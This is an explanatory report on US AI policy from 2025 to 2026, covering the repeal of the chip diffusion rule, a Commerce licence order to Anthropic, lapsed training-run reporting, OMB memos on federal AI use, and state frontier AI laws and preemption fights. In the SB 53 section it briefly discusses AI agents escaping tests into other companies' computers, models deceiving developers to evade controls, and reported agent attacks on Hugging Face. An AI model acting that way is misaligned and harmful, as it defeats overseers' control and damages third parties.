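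GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), issued on 12 May, distinguished Commerce's announced plan to repeal the diffusion rule from its announced decision not to enforce it in the meantime.

Commerce told the GAO in January 2026 that it had only begun to repeal the diffusion rule, which would remain in the Code until the repeal was complete. The GAO agreed that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal a rule, so it had no final repeal to review. The GAO's footnotes show that the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights were still in the Code on 17 April 2026.

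**The decision not to enforce.** Here Commerce lost. The Congressional Review Act borrows its definition of a rule from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions. The GAO found that the press release met each part of it:

- It was an agency statement, because Commerce was using its own powers under the 2018 export control law and not merely passing on a decision by the president.
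- It applied to everyone covered by the diffusion rule, and to the future.
- It put a new policy into effect, because Commerce had chosen not to enforce the diffusion rule against anyone.

Commerce replied that the announcement was only a first step and so was not final, relying on a test that courts use to decide when a company can sue an agency. The GAO considered that test irrelevant because the Act concerns Congress's power to review rules, not a private party's right to sue. It also rejected the argument on the facts. In 2024 it had decided that draft guidance from NIST was not yet a rule because NIST was asking for comments and planned to revise the text. Commerce had not asked for comments on its instruction to enforcement staff or described a later stage at which it might change the instruction.

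The GAO found that none of the Act's three exceptions applied. The press release did not concern a named company, and it was not about internal management or personnel. The third exception, for an agency's own procedures, was harder to rule out. Commerce argued that it had only announced how it would use its enforcement discretion, and the GAO accepted that an instruction to staff was a matter of agency procedure. But the exception covers only procedures that do not substantially affect the rights or duties of people outside the agency.

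Commerce cited two earlier decisions in its favour. In one, the Justice Department had adopted a "zero-tolerance" policy on prosecuting illegal entry. In the other, the Department of Homeland Security had ended a programme that returned some migrants to Mexico while they waited for hearings. The GAO found both cases different from Commerce's because immigration law still set the migrants' rights and duties, whatever the departments did. The Biden administration's temporary relief for student borrowers had been similar to these policies, since payments remained due and interest kept building up.

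Exporters, by contrast, no longer had to get the licences or file the reports that the diffusion rule required. The GAO found a closer match in a January 2026 decision on a press statement in which a federal regulator told some credit unions that they no longer had to report their income from overdraft fees. Commerce had also told the GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it hard to argue that the decision had no substantial effect on outsiders.

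The GAO concluded that Commerce should have sent the press release to Congress before the policy took effect. This is a persuasive reading of the Act, but it had little practical effect because the GAO cannot compel an agency to submit a rule or start enforcing one. Congress could have tried to overturn the non-enforcement policy by resolution, but that would have needed Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Even if the resolution had passed, Commerce could still have chosen which cases to pursue.

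The decision settled the diffusion rule's status for the time being. A year after Commerce declared it rescinded, the rule was legally in force, but nobody was enforcing it.

### A withdrawn replacement, then repeal

By then Commerce had already tried to replace the rule. It sent a draft to the White House for review in February 2026, a few weeks after its reply to the GAO, and withdrew it in March. The diffusion rule therefore stayed in the Code, and the department still lacked the new system it had promised in May 2025. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales also left the worldwide licence requirement and the weights control in place.

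BIS repealed most of the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, through the interim rule that also restricted chip rentals abroad. BIS stated in the new rule's summary that it had never enforced the diffusion rule and that the changes formalised the rescission announced in May 2025.

According to Holland & Knight, the repeal removed the following:

- the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips
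- the weights control, including its application to models trained abroad
- the exceptions for allied countries and small orders
- the authorisations for trusted data centre operators.

BIS kept two parts of the rule, according to Morrison Foerster. One lets exporters send advanced chips to private companies that develop, make or store them before delivery, as long as the chips are not going to an embargoed country or a company from one. Without it, a chip might need a separate licence to move from a factory to a packaging plant. The other extends US jurisdiction over foreign-made advanced chips to every destination, up from a smaller set in the earlier version. BIS needs that reach for the new restrictions on data centres, which also apply worldwide.

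The diffusion rule had merged the older licence requirement for China and other restricted countries into the worldwide one, so after the repeal BIS had to write the older requirement back into its regulations.

The Trump administration eventually accepted part of the Biden administration's reasoning. The five countries that the November rule singled out as diversion risks had all been in the diffusion rule's middle group. But the Trump administration required licences only where it saw a particular risk, and it set no national caps.

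In December 2025, the diffusion rule was dormant. By December 2026, BIS had dropped the country caps and the weights control and replaced the worldwide chip licence requirement with narrower ones. The repeal is an interim rule open for comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS could still change the details.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The weights control was still in the Code but dormant on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreign users access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department lifted the order on 30 June.

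Commerce used an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company. It had used the same tool for Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. BIS does not have to invite comments before sending such a letter, so it can act within days.

The letter also avoided the problem that the GAO had identified a month earlier. The Congressional Review Act exempts rules that address a named company and take account of its circumstances. A letter to Anthropic about two of its models would probably qualify for this exemption, unlike the press release that suspended the diffusion rule for everyone.

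The weights control would have been a poor way to restrict foreign use of Fable 5, even if BIS had been willing to use it. It restricted transfers of weights, but Anthropic's customers use its models over the internet without receiving the weights, so a customer in Paris or Delhi could have kept using the model. The control also let companies from the 18 allied countries receive weights without a licence under certain conditions, whereas the June order applied to foreign users in general. And Commerce would have had to enforce part of a rule that it had publicly condemned and told its staff to ignore.

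But the order was legally questionable for the same reason that the weights control was unsuitable. Export law covers the movement of goods, software and technology. When a foreign customer sends Anthropic a question, the model runs on computers the customer does not control, and the customer receives only an answer. BIS had earlier advised that computing capacity is a service outside its regulations, and WilmerHale later cited that advice against the November rule on rented chips. The advice applies at least as strongly to model access.

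The government could reply that some answers contain technology subject to export controls, such as detailed instructions for making a controlled product. Sending those answers abroad could count as an export whether a person or a model wrote them. That argument would support restricting particular answers, or perhaps a model that could not be stopped from producing them. It is a weaker basis for requiring a licence for all foreign use, most of which does not involve controlled technology.

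A second objection is that the letter was too broad. An is-informed letter is addressed to a single company, but this one affected every foreign customer of the two models. If BIS can restrict a widely used service this way, it can achieve much of what a general rule would do without publishing its reasons or hearing from the people affected. The need for speed may justify that in an emergency, but the justification weakens the longer the order lasts. This one ended after 18 days.

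Since 19 November 2026, the Commerce Control List has had no entry for model weights. To stop a developer from sending the weights of a dangerous closed model abroad, BIS would have to write a new rule or send another letter.

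## Reporting on large training runs, and rules for the government's own use of AI

The 10^26-operation threshold in the weights control came from Biden's Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report training runs above that size to the government. The order also led the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending and management, to write rules for the government's own use of AI. The reporting requirement ended when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but OMB issued a shorter version of its rules within three months.

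### What developers had to report

Biden told the Commerce Department to collect the information under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prepare American industry to supply the national defence. The Act allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what industry can do. A 2012 executive order had already delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which delegated it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

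On 26 January 2024 BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies that it believed were developing or planning the most capable general-purpose models. It then proposed a standing rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. American companies and individuals would have had to email BIS every quarter if they had done either of the following, or planned to within six months:

- train a model with more than 10^26 operations
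- acquire or build a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and links between machines faster than 300 gigabits per second.

A company that planned in April to start a large training run in August would have had to notify BIS by 15 April. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover its training plans and how it protected them, who held the model weights and how securely, and the results of its red-team tests. BIS could also ask about anything else related to safety or national security. BIS was particularly interested in tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

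BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. It would have kept the answers confidential. The proposal would not have let BIS delay or forbid a training run.

### Why the duty lapsed

The reporting duty ended even though it had a statutory basis and a national-security purpose. The Defense Production Act lets a president demand information that he finds "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", but it does not require him to ask AI developers for anything. That instruction came from Order 14110, so after the revocation BIS still had the power to demand the information but no longer had to use it.

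A final rule would have been harder to remove, but BIS had not issued one when Trump took office, 101 days after the comment period closed on 11 October 2024. The proposal also cited Order 14110 as part of its legal authority, and the order dictated much of what companies would report. Even a final rule might not have kept the reports coming, since Commerce used a press release to stop enforcing the diffusion rule four months after publishing it.

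The revocation did not bar BIS from repeating its 2024 survey under the Act and the 2012 order. BIS had argued that arms makers would build these models into aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software, so the government needed to know who could make them, how reliable they were and what an enemy could do with them. Rather than repeat the survey, Trump's officials pursued similar questions through CAISI's voluntary testing agreements. Companies may decline those agreements, but they were legally required to answer the survey.

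The reporting duty therefore counts as dropped in both December 2025 and December 2026.

### What 10^26 measures, and where it went next

The threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. BIS proposed to count one multiply-accumulate, the operation used to calculate a chip's TPP, as two operations. Unlike TPP, the count does not depend on the bit length of the numbers, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers.

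BIS's two thresholds give a sense of scale. A cluster exactly at the limit, running at its theoretical peak, would reach the training threshold in under two weeks:

**10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days**

In practice, training is slower than the cluster's peak speed, so it would take longer. Such a cluster would need about 50,500 Nvidia H200 chips at 8-bit precision, or about twice as many at 16-bit precision. In September 2024, BIS judged that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

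The threshold's main weakness is that it measures how much computation went into a model rather than what the model can do. BIS defined the models of concern by their dangerous abilities, such as helping non-experts make weapons, but the duty to notify depended only on the number of operations used in training. A developer with better data or methods could produce the same abilities with 5 × 10^25 operations and not have to notify BIS, while another might use 2 × 10^26 on a model that could only forecast the weather and would have to. Biden's order set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which shows how poorly a single number fits different fields.

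BIS defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, including later fine-tuning, but did not say whether developers had to add together the operations from separate runs of the same model. A developer that trained one model in two runs of 6 × 10^25 operations each could have argued that neither was reportable.

Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected to computing thresholds. Thresholds are practical because a developer can estimate the computation before training begins, when there is no model to test. They had no obvious substitute in a requirement that covered planned training runs. BIS also intended to update the threshold as the technology changed.

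The threshold of 10^26 operations is still in use, although the federal reporting requirement that relied on it has ended. The diffusion rule's control on model weights kept the threshold in federal regulations until November 2026. California and New York adopted it in their own laws on the most advanced models, and some federal bills use it too. Large developers therefore still have to count their training operations, mainly because of state law.

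### Two memoranda on the government's own AI

The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum safeguards to AI that affected people's rights or safety. Agencies had to stop using any system that fell short, unless it had an extension or a waiver.

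On 3 April 2025, ten days after Trump's 60-day deadline for revising M-24-10, OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The two memoranda have much the same structure.

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI uses | Every year, with a public version | Every year, with a public version |
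| Chief AI officer | Every agency | Every agency |
| Uses that need safeguards | "Rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" | "High-impact" |
| Uses presumed to qualify | Two lists of 14 entries each | One list of 15 entries |
| Minimum safeguards | Nine, plus six more for rights-impacting uses | Seven |
| Waivers | By the chief AI officer, with a written risk assessment | The same |
| Other relief | Extensions of up to a year | Exemption for limited pilot programmes |
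| Deadline for safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

The test for a covered use barely changed. Under both memoranda, a use is covered if the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. Both would cover software that flags a benefit claim as fraudulent and so leads an official to stop the payments, but not software that schedules the official's meetings.

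OMB kept its requirements for testing before deployment, impact assessments with independent review, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, appeals and public feedback. Impact assessments must still address unlawful discrimination, but agencies no longer have to test whether a system performs markedly worse for some demographic groups. They also no longer have to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them, or offer a human alternative to those who want to opt out. Dropping the notice requirement weakens the appeals process, because people who do not know AI was involved have little reason to challenge it.

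The list of uses presumed to qualify no longer includes election systems, emotion detection, or decisions on adoption and child custody. Agencies must still apply the safeguards to any of these uses that meets the general definition.

OMB also made it easier to take a listed use out of the category. M-24-10 allowed only the chief AI officer to do this, after a documented risk assessment, and required the officer to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. M-25-21 lets another official make the decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing.

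### Which duties rest on statute

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* pointed out that revoking the order did not undo what agencies had already done under it, so M-24-10 stayed in force until OMB replaced it. OMB could not have withdrawn M-24-10 without replacing it, because the AI in Government Act of 2020 required a memorandum on agencies' use of AI. A footnote in M-25-21 mentions this requirement.

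Other duties also have a statutory basis. OMB cites the 2020 Act for the compliance plans, which agencies must publish within 180 days of any new memorandum and every two years until 2036. It cites the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 for the inventories and for guidance on AI contracts. The inventories began under an executive order Trump signed at the end of his first term, and Congress wrote them into law two years later, according to FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*.

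In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), OMB said that listing every use of ordinary commercial software was impracticable, but that "statutory obligations" prevented agencies from leaving such uses out. It let them report 20 common uses collectively, such as drafting documents or sorting email. Agencies may not withhold a use from the public version merely to avoid embarrassment.

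The chief AI officers have a weaker legal basis. OMB relied on Order 14110 when it required them in 2024, and on two of Trump's own orders when it kept them in 2025. The legal basis for the safeguards is somewhere in between. OMB presents protecting privacy and civil rights as consistent with the 2020 Act, but neither memorandum cites a statute that requires the particular safeguards or requires agencies to stop using AI that lacks them. A later budget director could shorten the list of safeguards again without congressional approval.

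Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, called such documents "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into procedures agencies can follow. Both memoranda bind agencies but, by their own terms, give the public no rights, so enforcement falls mainly to OMB.

### What agencies had done by April 2026

Agencies were slow to produce the required documents. Compliance plans were due by 30 September 2025, and FedScoop found about 20 of them at 22 agencies. A government shutdown then delayed the inventories, which agencies had to publish by 28 January 2026.

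The combined inventory listed about 3,600 uses of AI, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Part of the increase came from better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began including research projects. The other agencies together still added about 1,000 uses.

The deadline for safeguards passed on 3 April 2026. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done:

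- The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all nine fields on safeguards for 90 high-impact systems in use, including tools that help doctors to review colonoscopies and breast scans. It moved four others back to development or retired them.
- The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. It listed only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information.
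- NASA said its single high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished.
- The State Department retired one high-impact use and gave no information about appeals for the other two.
- The General Services Administration did not sort its uses by risk at all.

FedScoop found the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security among those lagging. These two matter more than most because many of the uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact are in policing and immigration.

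Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact uses, updated its inventory about three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reported that the department had also removed some uses from the high-impact category. Customs and Border Protection reclassified a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had published in January. The department said it had reclassified a visa database with facial recognition because the database worked as a search tool and was not a principal basis for any decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, asked what had happened between April and July to systems with no published safeguards. OMB had told agencies to discontinue any that did not comply.

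The high-impact category may shrink further. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside it, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Yet M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among the uses presumed to be high-impact. The advice is consistent with M-25-21 only if the software's output is not a principal basis for rejecting anyone, which an applicant would find hard to check.

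M-24-10 counts as replaced at both dates. By December 2026 the inventories and chief AI officers were still in place, but the safeguards were weaker than in 2024. Almost all the evidence that agencies apply the safeguards comes from the agencies' own answers to OMB's form.

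## State AI laws and the attempts to override them

Trump ended the federal reporting duty by revoking an executive order, but a president cannot revoke a state law. The governors of California, New York and Illinois signed laws on the most advanced AI models between September 2025 and July 2026. Over roughly the same period, federal officials and members of Congress made six attempts to override state AI laws. By 4 December 2026, none had produced a federal statute or court ruling that displaced a state AI law. The pressure still had effects. Colorado replaced its 2024 law with a weaker one, and a Utah bill died after the White House objected to it.

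### Why an executive order cannot cancel a state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so when a state law conflicts with a federal one, courts apply the federal law. This is called preemption. Congress can preempt state laws expressly by passing a statute that bars states from regulating a subject. Courts can also find preemption where Congress did not write it into the statute, for example when a company could not obey both the federal and the state law. A federal agency's rule can preempt state law too, but only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject.

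No statute lets the president cancel state AI laws by executive order. He can order the Justice Department to sue a state over its law, but a judge then decides whether the law is valid. The department can argue that federal law preempts it, or that it violates the Constitution by restricting free speech or burdening trade between states too heavily.

### The laws on frontier developers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold from Biden's order (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "large frontier developer"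 is a frontier developer that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

California's law counts the operations used in later fine-tuning as well as those in the original training run, settling a question that BIS left open in its 2024 proposal. Two runs of 6 × 10^25 operations on the same model therefore bring its developer under the law.

Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. It may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. Large developers must also:

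- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and comply with it
- summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and state how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state a summary of the risks from their own internal use of their models, normally every three months
- give safety staff an anonymous way to report concerns.

A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Lutnick's 2025 mission statement for CAISI left out the last of these dangers.

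Each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but the law then requires the company to follow them. The company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and published its reasons, so the law probably would not have stopped the change.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if someone is injured. If an AI agent broke out of a test and into another company's computers without injuring anyone, the developer would have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. On that reading, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI may not have had to report the attack to California.

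Only the state attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which applies only to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million before passage, according to a California Legislature analysis, and limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

#### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws. She had negotiated changes because she thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

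The amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law, with the same thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk. They also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original amounts, so a first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York kept some stricter terms. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing, or having good reason to believe, that it happened. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and renewing it every two years. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and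 large developers will pay its costs. The office can also write rules and fine a developer $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (7 July according to the law firm Latham & Watkins). Unlike California and New York, it requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and undergo audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

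| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Civil penalties |

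Senator Jerry McNerney introduced another California bill, SB 813, in 2025. Under it, the state would approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and a certified developer would have a defence against some lawsuits over harm its models caused.

### Two defeats in Congress, 2025

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led an effort to ban state and local regulation of AI for ten years. Republicans put the ban in their main tax and spending bill. State attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

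Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried again in November, seeking to add similar language to the yearly defence bill, which lawmakers would use for chip controls a year later (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump backed him on social media, warning that China would catch up if 50 states each had their own rules. Opponents replied that the proposal had nothing to do with defence, and Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called it "a poison pill". Congress passed the defence bill without it.

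The Senate's vote is the clearest evidence that a ban on state AI laws had little support without federal rules to replace them. It is weaker evidence about support for preemption in general, because many senators who rejected the ban might accept a national standard.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He argued that 50 sets of rules made compliance hard, especially for start-ups, that some states required companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws regulated business beyond the state's borders. The order, printed in the Federal Register, set five main tasks:

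- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws.
- **A list.** The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, including any that required models to alter truthful outputs.
- **Money.** States on the list would lose access to certain broadband funds, and agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. A state could qualify for some grants by agreeing not to enforce its AI law.
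- **Agency action.** The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard that overrode conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when its ban on deceptive practices did so.
- **A bill.** Two White House advisers would write a proposal for Congress.

Trump ordered that the proposal for Congress not override state laws on child safety, most aspects of data centres, or the state's own use of AI. These exemptions applied only to the proposal, so the Justice Department could still sue over a child safety law.

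The order threatened states' funding from the $42.5 billion Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme. But the threat covered only "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building networks, and only as far as federal law allowed. Congress had created the programme to provide internet access, so a state that lost funds over its AI law could have argued in court that the Commerce Department had added a condition Congress never set.

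Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued within days that Trump had no power to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. By June 2026 the administration's effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In late November the outlet still listed a first court ruling as something to watch for.

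New York enacted the RAISE Act, which IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* called the first major state AI legislation to pass despite the order.

### The White House framework and the FTC's theory

The White House published its proposal for Congress on 20 March 2026. The proposal, which had no legal force of its own, called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC said it offered little protection.

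On 1 July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC argued that a state would be forcing a company to deceive its customers if it required the company to alter a model's truthful answers. The FTC therefore proposed that a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act was "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicted with the federal scheme.

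EPIC argued in its comments that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law, and the objection is strong. The FTC Act does not expressly preempt state consumer protection law, and states have long enforced their own versions beside it. A policy statement would tell courts how the FTC reads the Act but would not bind them. The preemption theory also applies only to state laws that require false outputs. It is hard to see how a duty to publish a safety plan could count as such a requirement, so the laws in California, New York and Illinois would probably survive even if a court accepted the theory.

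### Colorado replaces its law

Colorado's AI Act became law in 2024 but was not yet in force when Trump took office. It required companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how software treats protected groups. High-risk systems were those that made or strongly influenced decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the act with reservations and asked legislators to improve it.

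In August 2025, Colorado lawmakers delayed the start of the state's AI law from February 2026 to 30 June 2026. Trump's December 2025 order singled it out as a law that might force models to "produce false results" to avoid treating groups differently. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both challenged the law in court.

On 14 May 2026, before any judge had ruled on the lawsuits, Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. This left open whether federal law or the Constitution forbids a state to regulate AI as the original law had. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

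It is also unclear how much the federal government contributed. Lawmakers had postponed the Act months before Trump's order, and the governor had doubted it since signing it. The lawsuits probably added urgency, because the law was about to take effect and the state faced the cost of defending it.

### Utah's bill dies

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives and a former Google salesman, wrote HB 286, the AI Transparency Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill covered developers above California's computing threshold, with the strictest duties for companies with yearly revenue of $500 million or more. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days, and it would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. It would also have required a child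 protection plan from companies whose chatbots had a million monthly users and were likely to attract children.

A Utah House committee approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill went no further in the Senate. Fiefia withdrew it and plans to bring it back in the next session, according to Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

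The letter had no legal force, and Utah's senators could have ignored it. The bill may have failed for other reasons, but the timing and Fiefia's account of the opposition make the letter the most likely cause. The issue did not hurt Fiefia with Republican voters, and in June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

### Why some laws stood

Colorado's law would have imposed duties on businesses that used AI software, such as employers sorting job applications or banks assessing loans, while California's main duties fall on a small number of AI developers. The major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, according to SB 53's findings, and companies have less reason to fight a law that makes their competitors do what they already do. Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic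 supported the Illinois bill, though trade groups criticised it.

A law's subject also mattered. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, argued that a federal framework should distinguish protections such as child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". That distinction leaves room for safety reporting, but the administration had spent 2025 removing concerns such as discrimination from federal policy.

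Neither explanation works for Utah's HB 286, which used California's thresholds and 15-day deadline and included the child safety rules that Trump had said Congress should leave to the states. Its main weakness was political. The bill was not yet law and Republicans controlled the legislature, so a letter from a Republican White House could stop it without a court. The Democratic governors of California, New York and Illinois had much less reason to give way. Support could still cross party lines, as the Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*).

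Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, signed SB 5, a broad AI law, in 2026 after a leading technology trade group had asked him to veto it. This shows that a broad law can survive industry opposition, at least in its first months. With so few cases, the most likely explanation is that Colorado's law fell because the state's own government no longer wanted it, and that federal pressure worked best where the president's party was in charge.

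Colorado's AI law had been delayed but was still on the books in December 2025. By December 2026, a weaker law had replaced it. The state frontier AI laws do not count as survivors because they did not exist in January 2025, but states added them while federal officials were removing similar requirements.

### Fifty rulebooks

Industry opponents of state AI laws point first to how many there are. State lawmakers introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 of them, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. Its president, Matt Schruers, told a panel on 1 December 2026 that states could define AI products differently and impose conflicting duties. He gave the example of online safety laws that require websites to check users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect to do so. Small businesses would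 bear the heaviest costs, he said, and some services might leave certain states.

In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue. The government would collect it only if preemption sped up AI adoption, faster adoption raised productivity, and higher productivity produced more taxable income. CCIA assumed the sizes of these effects. If preemption sped up adoption by half as much as Wagener assumed, and the other effects stayed in proportion, the extra revenue would fall to about $280 billion.

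His figure also covers state AI laws in general, but the bills before Congress would leave many of them in force, including laws on children, privacy and consumer protection. The bills would therefore save less than his figure, even on CCIA's assumptions.

States reply that their frontier laws already work as a single national standard. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine judged that California, New York and Illinois had "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard", since developers will offer their models in all three. State lawmakers estimated that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026, Capitol News Illinois). Where the laws differ, a developer can usually comply with all of them by meeting the strictest. For example, a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.

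The states have the stronger case on frontier developers. The revenue threshold spares start-ups from the main duties, and companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford to file in three states. But Wiley's lawyers considered New York's version "another unique state standard", and each further state could add its own audit or registration. Schruers's argument is stronger for businesses that use AI, which may face different rules on hiring, lending and chatbots in every state where they operate. The federal bills would leave most of those laws in place.

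### From a ceiling to a floor

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Unlike the failed moratorium, it offered federal rules in return for preemption. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), states could not pass or enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but could still regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws, with state attorneys general enforcing the federal standards. The draft would also override a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks.

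The federal duties were in some ways tougher than the states'. Large developers would need an audit by a licensed independent auditor every six months, and violations could cost $1 million a day. A 30-day violation could therefore cost a company $30 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. But the federal transparency and audit rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

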